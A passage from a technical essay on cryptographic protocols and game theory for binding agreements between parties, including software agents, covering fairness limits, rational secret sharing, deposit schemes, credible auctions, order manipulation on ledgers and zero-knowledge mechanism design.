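When the output is a commitment, stopping early can leave one party bound and the other free. Suppose the car buyer and seller compute a contract signed by both, with a price of 9,500 dollars. If the buyer receives it first and stops before the seller does, the buyer can enforce it later or discard it if a better car turns up, while the seller can do neither. Lindell also uses contract signing to show why fairness can be crucial.

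Conditional disclosure has a similar weakness. If the two countries compute everything in one run, country 1 might learn where the weak point is and stop before country 2 receives the signed promise not to attack it. This is another reason to complete the commitment before disclosing anything.

### What two parties can compute fairly

In 2008, Gordon, Hazay and colleagues showed in *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* that two parties can fairly compute any function that has a small enough range of possible inputs and contains no "embedded XOR", including AND, OR and Yao's comparison of two millionaires' wealth. For about twenty years before that, most cryptographers had believed that Cleve's theorem left nothing interesting for two parties to compute fairly.

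XOR, or addition modulo 2, is a problem for fairness because a fair protocol for it would also be a perfect coin toss. If either Ana or Ben enters a random bit, the sum is random whatever the other enters. A function contains an embedded XOR if each party has two inputs on which the function behaves like XOR or its opposite. Some functions with an embedded XOR can still be computed fairly. *Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions* (Asharov, Beimel and colleagues, 2014) establishes which functions with a one-bit result can be computed fairly.

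AND avoids the problem because Ben can fill in the answer himself if Ana stops:

1. Ana and Ben run the protocol up to the point where they hold shares of the result, with tags to prevent false announcements.
2. Ben sends Ana his share, and she reads the result. If he refuses, neither has learned anything, and she takes the result to be 0.
3. Ana sends Ben her share. If she refuses, he takes his own bit as the result.

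If Ana entered 1, the result is the same as Ben's bit, so he has the right answer. If she entered 0, she has learned nothing about his bit. When she then stops, he gets the result he would have got if she had entered 1, which she was free to do.

This is useful for agents that only need to find out whether they both accept a public program text. If they instead need to compare two secret texts, and there are only two possible texts, checking whether the texts match is XOR with the answer reversed, so Cleve's theorem rules out a fair protocol.

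*Complete Fairness in Multi-Party Computation Without an Honest Majority* shows that any number of parties can compute OR fairly, even if all but one of them are corrupt. The same holds for AND, because the parties can flip their bits, compute OR and flip the result. A hundred agents could therefore find out fairly whether all of them accept a text.

But a fair protocol for AND gives Ben only the result. If Ana stops and he concludes that the result is 1, he has no signature from her to hold her to it.

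### False inputs and repeated questions

A protocol that perfectly imitates the ideal third party will still accept false inputs and answer leading questions. Lindell gives the example of two people who want to know which of them earns more. If one enters the highest possible salary and then follows the protocol honestly, the protocol will report that this person earns more.

One remedy is to require signed inputs. For example, an employer signs a statement of an employee's salary, and the protocol checks the signature inside the computation without showing the statement to the other party. Lindell notes that this can add significant overhead. The signed statement also has to include the person's name and the date, or people could reuse old statements or use someone else's.

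Signed inputs bring back a trusted third party, but with a smaller role, since an employer who signs one salary never sees the other. Signed inputs work only for facts that someone else can vouch for, such as an army's strength, and not for the most a car buyer would pay. When the input is a program, a signature can show who wrote or approved it, but not that the program will control the agent after the computation ends.

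The output can also give away a secret, because, as Chaum and colleagues observe, the result of any non-trivial function reveals something about the inputs. The parties can limit this by making the output less precise. Suppose a car buyer and seller set the price at the midpoint of their limits, rounded to the nearest 500 dollars. A buyer with a limit of 10,000 who sees a price of 9,500 learns only that the seller's limit is between 8,500 and 9,500. But rounding will make some deals fail. If the seller's limit is 9,600 and the buyer's is 9,700, the rounded price is 9,500, which the seller won't accept.

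Small leaks add up over repeated runs. If Ben's programs can read Ana's limit but return only one bit each, he can submit one that returns the first binary digit, then one that returns the second, and so on. 14 runs are enough to learn any limit up to 16,383.

The output gate stops this attack, because Ana's condition would reject such programs. But Ben can still learn from whether the gate opens. Suppose Ana's program accepts any agreement that gives her at least 1.5. Ben submits a program that would give her 1.1, then one that would give her 1.2, and so on until the gate opens at 1.5. If he loses nothing from the failed attempts, he finds her minimum without seeing her code.

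Changes in who takes part can be just as revealing. If Ana and four other agents compute the sum of their private numbers, and the four then repeat the computation without her, the difference between the two sums is her number. Either sum alone would reveal much less about her number.

Ana can protect herself by limiting in advance how much she reveals. A run with a k-bit output reveals at most k bits to Ben, so m runs reveal at most km bits. The strictest rule allows each identity only one run with a given secret, so Ben has to make his best offer the first time. This works only if Ana can recognise Ben when he comes back.

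### One actor with many copies

The limits in the table count parties, and a protocol identifies a party only by a key or a network address. Dodis and Rabin describe a single adversary who controls and coordinates all the faulty parties. So if one actor runs fifty copies of an agent, all fifty count towards the limit together.

Suppose 100 independent agents want to run a joint computation that anyone may join. An actor who adds 50 copies controls a third of the 150 parties, which is already too many for the protocol of Ben-Or and colleagues. With 101 copies, the actor has a majority of the 201 parties and can read every input in any of the honest-majority protocols by pooling the copies' shares. The copies don't need to send any false messages, so nobody would notice. An actor would find it very hard to recruit 101 banks or universities for this, but may be able to run 101 copies of a program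 for little more than the cost of the computing time.

Copies of the same model can be a problem even when nobody intends to cheat. If each of 100 agents independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least half of them are is less than one in 10²³. If all 100 are copies that share the same flaw, that chance could be as high as 10%.

One response is to count owners instead of agents and give each owner a single key. A registry would then have to check who owns each agent and detect owners who register under several names. The registry would be another trusted third party, although it would not see the agents' private inputs.

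The agents could instead use a protocol that tolerates up to n − 1 malicious parties out of n. Extra copies then can't expose an honest agent's input beyond what the output reveals, but any one of them can stop the computation. If the honest agents exclude that copy and start again, another copy can stop it again. An actor with 101 copies could do this 101 times, and might see the output each time before stopping the computation.

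In a deal between two parties, Ana doesn't depend on a majority, since Ben can't reconstruct her input without her share. But he can evade the rule of one run per identity. If 14 of his copies approach her under different names and each learns one binary digit of her limit, they can combine the digits.

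## Whether self-interested parties will follow the protocol

The guarantees in the previous section depend on some number of parties being honest. Ana and Ben will each follow the protocol only if they benefit from doing so, and each knows this about the other. This makes the problem harder because no one can be assumed to be honest, but also easier because punishment can deter self-interested parties, while it may not deter malicious ones.

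### Advice without an adviser

Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000), in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, replace a mediator that only gives advice. Their example is the game of chicken, with these payoffs:

| | Ben swerves | Ben drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Ana swerves | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Ana drives on | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In two equilibria, one driver swerves and the other drives on, and their payoffs total 6. In a third, each driver swerves half the time and averages 2.5, because they crash in a quarter of cases. If they toss a public coin to decide who swerves, each averages 3.

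A mediator can do better by picking one of the three outcomes other than the crash, each with probability one third, and privately telling each driver only their own move. Each driver then averages (4 + 1 + 5)/3 = 10/3, for a total of 20/3.

The drivers are free to ignore this advice, but neither gains by doing so if the other follows it:

- If the mediator tells Ana to drive on, she knows that Ben will swerve. She gets 5 by obeying and 4 by swerving.
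- If it tells her to swerve, Ben is equally likely to swerve or drive on. She gets (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 by obeying and (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 by driving on.

Economists call such a lottery a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The advice has to be private, because if Ana learned that the mediator had told both of them to swerve, she would drive on. The mediator also cannot make the outcome where both swerve more likely than either of the other two, because Ana would then gain by driving on whenever it told her to swerve.

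The drivers also have to know which lottery the mediator uses. Dodis and Rabin point out that a mediator can make everyone worse off. If the lottery included the crash instead of the outcome in which both swerve, obeying would still be an equilibrium, but each driver would average only 2.

Two players with unlimited computing power can't replace this mediator just by talking. *On Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation for Realizing Correlated Equilibria in Games* (Wang, Rane and Ishwar, 2013) shows that if they can send messages at the same moment, the most they can do securely is agree on a public random number and then each choose a move independently. Their best even split in chicken is then 3 each. If they have to take turns, they can't securely agree on a public random number.

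Dodis and colleagues therefore assume that the players' computing power is limited. Their protocol uses a type of encryption that lets anyone add a number to an encrypted number without knowing the key. Adding 0 produces a fresh encryption of the same number, which nobody can link to the old one. If both players follow the rules, it works like this:

1. Ana takes the list of three pairs of moves, shuffles it, encrypts every move separately, and sends the result to Ben.
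2. Ben picks one pair at random. He adds 0 to Ana's move and a random number to his own, and sends both back.
3. Ana decrypts her move. She also decrypts Ben's, but sees only the disguised number, which she returns to him.
4. Ben subtracts his random number and learns his move.

Ana doesn't know which pair Ben picked, and Ben doesn't know how she shuffled the list. To prevent cheating, Ana proves in zero knowledge that she encrypted the agreed list, and Ben proves that he picked a pair from it. With some optimisation, the full version takes five messages. For n pairs and a security parameter k, it needs about 1.5nk of these additions to encrypted numbers, or about 180 for three pairs and k = 40.

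### Punishing a player who stops

Ana learns her move before Ben learns his. If her move is to swerve, her expected payoff falls from 10/3 to 2.5, so she may want to break off the protocol. A cryptographic protocol can't prevent this, but if she breaks off, the two cars are still heading towards each other and both drivers still have to choose a move.

What Ana gains by stopping depends on what Ben does next. Suppose he swerves two thirds of the time, as he would have done under the protocol. Ana then drives on and averages 10/3. If she stops only when her move is to swerve, her overall average is

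(2/3)(10/3) + (1/3)(5) = 35/9,

or about 3.89, which is more than she would get by following the protocol.

Ben should instead drive on whenever Ana quits the protocol. She can then get at most 1, by swerving, so she does better to continue and get 2.5. Dodis and colleagues show that this kind of punishment works for every correlated equilibrium in a two-player game without private types. Whichever move the protocol recommends to Ana is her best reply to what Ben is likely to do, so she gets at least as much from it as she would if he were trying to hurt her.

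A lost message could be dangerous here. If Ana's message never arrives, Ben concludes that she has stopped sending them, and Ana, who gets no reply, concludes the same about him. Each then drives on to punish the other, and they crash.

The punishment also has to be credible. It is credible in chicken, because Ben gets 5 if he drives on and Ana swerves. But in some games he can hurt Ana only by hurting himself, so once she has stopped he would rather not do it. Game theorists call this an empty threat. Dodis and Rabin suggest that Ben could instead switch to whichever equilibrium of the original game is worst for Ana. He would then have no reason to back down, but this can support only agreements that give each player at least as much as their worst equilibrium. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* gives a version of the protocol without empty threats for some correlated equilibria.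 It can't be extended to all of them. *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, by Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, shows that for some two-player games every cryptographic replacement for the mediator involves empty threats.

Dodis and Rabin mention two further problems. If several players collude, punishing one of them may benefit another, and if players have private types, the others may not know what would hurt them. Ana and Ben would still need a mediator that can act for them in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where advice is useless.

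### Why nobody wants to send the last share

Ana may also want only the information that the protocol produces. Once she has it, the others may have no way to punish her.

*Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) gives the example of heirs to a pot of gold who each hold a share of the secret of its location. Suppose the gold is worth 30 and is split equally among those who learn the location, and that Ana, Ben and Carla need all three of their shares to find it. They agree to announce their shares simultaneously.

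If Ben and Carla both announce their shares, Ana can find the gold whether or not she announces hers. She gets 10 if she announces it and 30 if she doesn't. If either of the others stays silent, she gets nothing whatever she does. So she never loses by keeping her share to herself, and sometimes gains. Ben and Carla reason the same way, so no one announces a share and no one finds the gold.

Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, show that this problem arises whenever players want above all to learn the secret and also prefer that fewer others learn it. Spreading the exchange over several rounds doesn't help if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to reveal anything in that round, so the round before it becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Halpern and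 Teague extend this result to multiparty computation of any function whose result can vary, and note that all the standard protocols had a known maximum length.

Their solution is to make the last round random. Dodis and Rabin describe a simple version, in which the heirs repeat these steps:

1. They run a secure computation that deals everyone a new share. With probability α these are shares of the real location, and otherwise they are shares of a dummy value. Nobody can tell which from their own share.
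2. Everyone announces their new share at the same moment.
3. If anyone stays silent, the others stop for good.
4. If the shares add up to the dummy value, they start again. Otherwise they have found the gold.

If Ana stays silent, she gets the whole 30 with probability α, but otherwise she never finds the gold. Staying silent is therefore worth 30α to her, while announcing her share is worth 10. She does better by announcing it if α is less than one third. At α = 1/4, the heirs need four rounds on average.

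With a hundred heirs who each get a hundredth of the gold, α would have to be below 1/100, so they would need more than a hundred rounds on average. The more a player could gain by being the only one to know, the longer this protocol takes. Somebody also has to know roughly how large that gain is to choose α.

The announcements must be simultaneous. If Ana saw the other shares before she announced hers, she could check whether they were real and stay silent only when they were. Sealing the shares in cryptographic envelopes first wouldn't prevent this, because someone would still have to open theirs last.

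The players also need a reason to enter their true inputs. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla want to compute the XOR of three private bits. If Ana enters the opposite of her bit, everyone gets the wrong answer, but only she knows to flip it back. AND fails for a different reason. If Ana's bit is 0, she already knows the result is 0, so she has no need to enter her bit truthfully. Dodis and Rabin report that these are the only two ways a function can fail, provided that players care much more about learning the result than about keeping it from others. Most functions, including majority, fail in neither way. For functions that give players a reason to be truthful with a trusted third party, Halpern and Teague show that their random protocol can replace the third party.

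When agents use AND to decide whether to cooperate, they care about what happens as a result, and usually not about being the only one to know the output.

### Colluders and unpredictable players

In larger groups, some players may collude and others may act unexpectedly. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* cites studies of Gnutella, a file-sharing network where users gained nothing by sharing. Nearly 70% of users shared no files, but the top 1% of hosts supplied almost half of all responses. Perhaps those hosts enjoyed sharing, but a prediction based on the obvious incentives would have been wrong about them.

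In 2006, Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern therefore combined two requirements. An agreement is k-resilient if no group of up to k players can gain by deviating together, an idea that goes back to Aumann's work in 1959. It is t-immune if deviations by up to t players never hurt the others, which is the requirement they added. It is (k, t)-robust if it meets both requirements and the colluders can't gain even with help from the t unpredictable players. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021) distinguishes ordinary resilience, where the colluders can't all gain, from strong resilience, where none of them can.

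One of the two requirements can be met without the other. Suppose ten agents are negotiating, and each gets 2 if they all stay. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No group of any size gains by leaving, but if even one agent leaves for reasons of its own, everyone who stays gets 0 instead of 2.

When a mediator can achieve a (k, t)-robust result, the players may be able to achieve it by talking among themselves. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2008) works out how many players this takes. Some of its conditions involve a punishment strategy, which the remaining players can use to leave up to k + t deviators worse off than under the agreement. In the negotiation, the others could punish a deviator by walking out. In the table below, "approximate" means that a player can gain at most a small amount ε by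 deviating.

| Number of players n | What the players need | What they get | Two agents, k = 1, t = 0 | Largest k for ten agents, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | Nothing further | Exact replacement in a bounded time | No | 2 |
| n > 2k + 3t | A punishment strategy and known payoffs | Exact replacement in a finite average time | No | 3 |
| n > 2k + 2t | Broadcast | Approximate replacement | No | 3 |
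| n > k + 3t | Cryptography | Approximate replacement | Yes | 6 |
| n > k + t | Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | Approximate replacement | Yes | 8 |

All the rows assume that players can send each other private messages. The first row is the one-third limit for malicious parties, applied to colluders and unpredictable players combined. Within this limit, the protocol of Ben-Or and colleagues is enough, and players don't need to know what the others want. The protocols in the later rows can tolerate more colluders because they rely on punishment, broadcast or limits on computing power.

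Abraham and colleagues also prove that these thresholds are tight. With fewer players, there is always some game in which the same means can't replace the mediator. (The last row needs no such proof, because with fewer players than it requires, every player might deviate.) Suppose, for example, that one player is selfish and another is unpredictable. Six players with a punishment strategy can replace any suitable mediator exactly, but five can't always do so even approximately without broadcast or cryptography. Four need a public-key infrastructure as well as cryptography.

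Two agents always need cryptography, and their protocol may take a long time to run. Abraham and colleagues use a two-player version of the secret-sharing game to show that in some games the average running time must depend on the payoffs, even if the players can punish each other. The five-message protocol for chicken avoids this dependence because the drivers start with no private information.

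Three selfish players with a punishment strategy can finish a protocol in constant average time, but no protocol with a fixed maximum number of rounds works for every game. If the players know when the protocol must end, the punishment stops being effective at some point before then. Abraham and colleagues conclude that an earlier published three-player protocol can't be correct in general, because its number of rounds is bounded. They find a similar error in a two-player protocol. Specialists made these subtle mistakes, so a new protocol for agents probably needs a formal proof before anyone relies on it.

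Even a protocol that correctly replaces a mediator may create equilibria that the game with the mediator did not have. Dodis and Rabin describe a stronger kind of replacement that keeps exactly the same equilibria. But it requires physical envelopes and a ballot box that shuffles them, and standard computational assumptions are not enough to build these in software.

### When messages can take any amount of time

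Most of these results assume that the players act in rounds and that every message arrives on time, which the internet doesn't guarantee. Halpern and Teague believed that rational secret sharing would be impossible without such a guarantee.

Larger groups can do more than this suggests. In *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018) assume that every message eventually arrives, but nobody knows when. They look for agreements that nobody gains by deviating from, however long the delays.

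The game also needs a rule for what happens if a player waits forever. One option is to fix a default move for each player as part of the game. The other is for each player to leave a kind of will, with instructions for an executor to follow if the player never gets to act. If Ana's will can instruct her executor to punish Ben when his message never arrives, he has less reason to withhold it. A software agent could easily write such a will, but someone would have to carry it out.

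In the worst case, delays raise the number of players needed by k + t:

| | Messages arrive on time | Messages can take any time | The same, with a small chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment, payoffs unknown | n > 3k + 3t | n > 4k + 4t | n > 3k + 3t |
| Punishment in a will, payoffs known | n > 2k + 3t | n > 3k + 4t | n > 2k + 3t |

With one unpredictable player among ten agents, the exact versions now tolerate only one selfish player, with or without punishment. If the agents accept a small chance of error, they can tolerate two colluders without punishment and three with it, as many as when messages arrive on time. Ana and Ben meet none of these conditions, even if both are merely selfish, because the lowest threshold requires more than two players.

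*Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* also sketches how to turn a solution to the mediator problem into a secure computation that tolerates t malicious parties. Where such a computation is impossible, replacing every such mediator must therefore be impossible too, even if the parties are assumed to be selfish.

### When following the protocol costs too much

The games so far limited some players' computing power but deducted nothing from their payoffs for using it. In *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, Halpern and Pass (2008) use a one-player game to show why such a cost matters. You see a large odd number and have to say whether it is prime. A correct answer pays 2 dollars and a wrong one costs 1,000, but you can give up and take 1 dollar. In standard game theory, the only equilibrium is to give the right answer. But if working it out costs more than a dollar,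 you should give up.

In their model, each player chooses a program, and the player's payoff depends on the actions and on how much computation the programs use. This could change Ana and Ben's decision in chicken. The protocol gives each of them 10/3, while a public coin gives 3. If tossing the coin barely reduces their payoffs, the protocol is worth running only if the computation it requires reduces each payoff by less than a third of a point.

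Parties also have less incentive to check a proof if checking takes effort. Suppose that checking Ana's proof lowers Ben's payoff by 0.1. If she never cheats, the check is a waste, so he skips it. But then she can encrypt a list that always tells her to drive on and him to swerve, and gets 5. If he catches her, he drives on and she gets 1. She has no reason to cheat if he checks more than 5/12 of the time, since 5 − 4 × 5/12 = 10/3, which is her payoff if she doesn't cheat. Catching her raises Ben's payoff from 1 to 5, so checking is worth the 0.1 only if she cheats at least one time in forty. In equilibrium, Ana cheats occasionally and Ben checks some of the time, even though the proof makes cheating easy to detect.

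In other cases, the burden of computation helps players cooperate. Suppose Ana and Ben play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly fifty times, and both use tit for tat. Ana could gain 2 by defecting in the last round, but her program would have to keep count of the rounds. If each round is worth 10% less to her than the one before, that gain is worth only about 0.01 at the start. If the memory for a counter lowers her payoff by more than this, she does better by sticking to tit for tat. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* uses the same reasoning to explain why people often cooperate in such games.

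Halpern and Pass also ask what a protocol must do to replace a mediator in every game, including games where computation lowers a player's payoff. Players must be willing to run the protocol honestly whenever they would be willing to give the mediator their true inputs and follow its advice. Under mild assumptions about payoffs, this requirement is equivalent to a strict form of cryptographic security, in which the simulator must do as much harm as the real attacker with about the same amount of computation.

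The definition requires privacy without mentioning it. If the protocol leaked to Ben something about Ana's input, he could profit from the leak in some game, and she would then refuse to run the protocol even though she would have trusted the mediator.

A protocol that has to work for all selfish players in all games needs roughly the same protection as one designed to withstand malicious parties. Halpern and Pass suggest that simpler protocols may be enough if the designers know more about the players, for example that they prefer to compute less, don't want to be caught cheating, or don't mind revealing part of their input.

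## Making the computed result binding

Even if Ana and Ben both follow the protocol, they only learn the result. To make that result binding, they have to give the computation control over something they value.

### Keys and control

On a ledger such as Ethereum, moving money out of an account requires a digital signature that only the holder of the account's secret key can produce. A computation can hold this key. Ana and Ben can create it inside an MPC protocol that gives each of them only a share and signs only what the agreed program prescribes.

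Suppose the car buyer puts 10,000 dollars into such an account. If the midpoint is 9,500, the protocol signs a payment of 9,500 to the seller and 500 back to the buyer. The account also needs a rule that refunds the buyer after a deadline, since either party could block the payment by going silent. The protocol should compute the price and the signature in the same run, because otherwise the buyer could look at the price, refuse to help sign, and wait for the refund. Even then, an unfair protocol lets a party stop after seeing the output.

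A smart contract can make payment for a file depend on the seller releasing the key that decrypts it. The seller first sends the buyer the encrypted file, with a zero-knowledge proof that it is the right one. The contract holds the buyer's money and pays the seller only if the seller publishes the key before a deadline. It checks the key against a stored fingerprint, a short number computed from the key that doesn't reveal it. Once the key is published, the buyer can read it on the ledger.

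The parties can also delegate the action itself to a contract. If Bill's blue cap and Rose's red one were digital items, Bill and Rose could transfer them to a contract that swaps the caps if both arrive in time and otherwise returns them. Neither person would then have a decision left to make, so the contract wouldn't need to punish anyone. It would serve as Monderer and Tennenholtz's mediator, but only for actions it can carry out.

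### Deposits

For other actions, the parties can leave money that they lose if they break the agreement. Schwartzbach (2021), in *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing*, describes a general version that a smart contract can run:

1. Each party pays a deposit to the contract.
2. The parties play the game.
3. The contract receives a signal about what happened, which may be wrong or incomplete.
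4. It repays each deposit, minus whatever the signal says that party should lose.

Suppose Ana and Ben each deposit 2.5 and lose it if they defect, and the signal is always right. Their payoffs are then:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| Ana defects | 2.5, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |

Ana now does better by cooperating, whatever Ben does. Any deposit larger than the 2 she could gain by defecting would have the same effect. She also needs to know that Ben has paid his deposit. The contract can return hers if his doesn't arrive by a deadline.

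If the contract detects a defection only with probability ε, the deposit has to be larger. Schwartzbach also wants a safety margin δ, so that a party who deviates ends up at least δ worse off than an honest one. Parties may have reasons to cheat that their payoffs leave out, such as spite or revenge. If cheating gains a party g, a deposit of

(g + δ)/ε

is enough. For Ana, g is 2. With a margin of 1, she has to deposit 3 if the contract always detects a defection, and 30 if it detects one in ten.

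Schwartzbach also proves a lower limit for any scheme that pays out no more than it takes in. The largest deposit must be at least

Δ + c·δ√n/s,

where n is the number of parties, s the number of different signals the contract can receive, Δ the deposit needed with no margin at all, and c a constant. In a given game, the deposit therefore has to rise at least in proportion to the margin, and no cleverer design of the payments can avoid this.

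Deposits can also enforce the rules of the computation. Some MPC protocols detect cheating only with a certain probability, but when they do, they produce a certificate that anyone can check. They are usually much more efficient than protocols that stop every false message, and Schwartzbach shows that a deposit of the size above makes cheating in them unprofitable. A deposit against stopping early needs no division by ε, because stopping early is always visible. In the coin toss over who fights, a forfeit above 2 would stop Ana from quitting after she lost.

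This is consistent with Halpern and Teague's result that selfish players won't finish a protocol with a fixed last round. Schwartzbach assumes that everything has a price in money, so the scheme would not deter an heir who would give up any sum to be the only one who knows where the gold is. Schwartzbach also excludes false inputs by defining a party's true input as whatever it sends.

A less reliable signal also requires larger deposits. In one of Schwartzbach's examples, a buyer agrees to pay 100 dollars for an item that is worth 50 to the seller. If they disagree about whether it arrived, a jury decides, and it is wrong one time in ten. For cheating to cost either of them at least 100 dollars, the buyer has to deposit 225 dollars and the seller about 56. If the jury were wrong four times in ten, the buyer would have to deposit 600. If it did no better than a coin toss, no deposit would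 work, because a cheat would be no more likely to lose the money than an honest party.

Deposits are weakest against rare opportunities for a very large gain, because a deposit based on the usual gain from cheating will not deter a party that could gain a hundred times more. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reports that most deployed systems relied on monitoring and penalties of this kind, and that attackers had caused $20 million in losses by exploiting commitments with lopsided payoffs.

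### What happens outside the system

A contract can bind only the accounts and actions it controls or monitors. Suppose Ben pays Ana for the exclusive use of a design, and a contract bars her agent's account from ever selling it again. Ana can start a second copy of the agent with a new account and sell the design there, because the contract monitors only the first account.

A deposit helps if someone can trace the second account to Ana, but it has to cover what all her copies could gain. If each of ten copies can gain 2 by defecting, Ana needs to have more than 20 at stake. Outsiders can also raise the deposit needed. If Carla would pay Ana 5 to defect against Ben, Ana gains 7 by defecting, and a deposit of 2.5 no longer deters her.

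Binding the agent's owner is harder. An agent that has handed over its key can't take the money back, but its owner may still be able to cancel a bank transfer, refuse to ship the car, or switch the agent off. To guard against this, Ben needs the owner to be bound too, by a legal contract or a deposit of the owner's own money. Someone also has to tell the ledger what happened in the outside world, which again requires a third party like Schwartzbach's jury.

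### An operator nobody can check

So far the operator who computes the result has followed the agreed rules. Suppose the car buyer, whose limit is 10,000 dollars, and the seller, whose limit is 9,000, instead send their limits to a human intermediary, who is supposed to announce the midpoint, 9,500. The intermediary tells the buyer that the price is 9,800 and the seller that it is 9,200, and keeps the 600 difference. Neither has any reason to suspect this, because the buyer concludes that the seller's limit was 9,600 and the seller concludes that the buyer's was 9,400.

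In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) study this kind of cheating by auctioneers who talk to each bidder privately. They call a deviation safe if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation, and an auction credible if the auctioneer can't gain from a safe deviation. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If Ana bids $100 and the next bid is $60, the auctioneer can charge her $99, because she can't tell whether someone else bid that much. They quote an auctioneer from Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot.

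Their main result is a trilemma. An auction can have any two of the following properties but not all three:

| | Each bidder answers only once | Honesty is best whatever the others do | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price auction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending auction | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so the auctioneer can't inflate the price. But bidders then have to guess how far below their true valuation they can safely bid.

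In an ascending auction, the auctioneer could invent a rival to push up the price, but the real bidder might quit. Suppose every bidder's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars, and the last rival drops out at 70. The auctioneer can sell to Ana for 70 now, or pretend that the rival is still bidding and try for 80. Since Ana is still in, her valuation is between 70 and 100, so she stays to 80 with probability two thirds. Trying for 80 therefore earns about 53 dollars on average, so the auctioneer does better to stop at 70.

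The trilemma holds for auctions that maximise the seller's revenue and in which only the winner pays, when the bidders' valuations are independent and follow the same distribution. It also depends on the auctioneer being able to give each bidder a different account of the auction. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020) limits this ability by using cryptographic commitments. Each bidder commits to a hidden bid, the auctioneer forwards all the commitments to every bidder, and the bidders then reveal their bids.

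The auctioneer can still add fake bids and decide which to open after seeing the real ones. If the real bids are 75 and 60, and the auctioneer has sealed fakes of 70 and 90, opening only the 70 raises the price from 60 to 70. The remedy is a fine for every bid left unopened. Here, any fine above 10 dollars would remove the gain, and the paper shows when a large enough fine exists in general.

### Profits from choosing the order

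A smart contract seems to reduce the problem of a dishonest operator, but not remove it. Every computer that maintains the ledger runs the same code and can check the result, but someone still sees the instructions first and chooses the order in which the ledger processes them.

Suppose an automatic exchange holds 1,000 dollars and 1,000 tokens, and sets its prices so that the product of the two amounts stays at a million. Ana orders 100 dollars' worth of tokens. The exchange would then hold 1,100 dollars and 909.1 tokens, so she should get 90.9 tokens. She accepts anything above 82, in case the price moves before the ledger reaches her order. The operator sees her order and puts its own first, buying 47.6 tokens for 50 dollars. This raises the price, and Ana gets only 82.8 tokens. Right after her order, the operator sells its 47.6 tokens for 59.7 dollars, making 9.7 dollars without breaking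 any rule of the ledger.

Sun and colleagues attribute such profits, known as maximal extractable value (MEV), to mediators who play strategically. They estimate that several million to billions of dollars are at stake in decentralised commitment systems, and they expect the same behaviour if AI agents use such systems to commit to each other. For example, if Ana's contract accepts any deal worth at least 1.5 to her, the operator can read this before anyone else and submit an offer worth exactly 1.5 to her.

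Sealing the instructions until the order is fixed would hide this information, though the operator could still omit some instructions. Replacing the ledger with a single trusted mediator might not help either. Sun and colleagues point out that a mediator who certifies which program each agent is running could take bribes to certify the wrong one, and that no single agent could prove it.

### Proving that a hidden rule was followed

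Publishing the rules lets everyone check that the operator has followed them, but it also reveals any secrets they contain. The poet Goethe tried to avoid this by using a third party. He wanted to know how much his publisher valued one of his works, so he left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and asked the publisher for an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the minimum, the publisher would pay only the minimum, and so had no reason to understate his valuation. But the lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount, and Goethe did not find out how much more the work was worth to the publisher.

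Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, replace the lawyer with zero-knowledge proofs. For a seller and one buyer, it works like this:

1. The seller sends the rule in a cryptographic envelope, with a proof that it has the properties the buyer cares about, for example that honesty is the buyer's best policy.
2. The buyer states their valuation.
3. The seller announces the result, with a proof that it follows from the rule in the envelope.

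In the simplest case, the rule is a price, such as 5, which is 101 in binary. Everyone knows two numbers, here 2 and 3, and does all arithmetic modulo 23. For each binary digit, the seller picks a random exponent from 1 to 10 and sends 2 raised to that exponent if the digit is 0, or 3 raised to it if the digit is 1. For the first digit, the seller picks 4 and sends 12, the remainder when 3⁴ = 81 is divided by 23. The buyer can't tell that this stands for a 1, because 2¹⁰ also leaves a remainder of 12.

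To change the digit to 0 later, the seller would have to find the exponent 10. This is easy with numbers this small, but nobody knows a feasible way to find the exponent when the modulus has hundreds of digits and the two base numbers are random. If the buyer then states a valuation of 4, the seller proves that the price is higher than 4 without revealing anything else about it.

Canetti and colleagues prove that the same approach works for any rule and any number of players. A smartwatch could do the computation for their pricing examples. In principle, Ana could use the method to prove that her program cooperates with every program that meets a certain condition, without revealing the least she would accept.

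The proofs let the buyer detect a false result, but they don't force the seller to do anything, so a court or a forfeited deposit still has to provide the punishment. The basic protocol hides only the rule, so the seller learns the buyer's valuation even if there is no sale. Ana and Ben would need MPC to hide both the rule and the valuation.

### Commitments that outsiders can check afterwards

A court can punish Ana for breaking a promise only if it can tell that she broke it. This is easy if she promised to pay 100 dollars, but hard if she promised to decide in a certain way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore examines what players can achieve with promises that others can check by watching the players' actions, without inspecting how the players decide.

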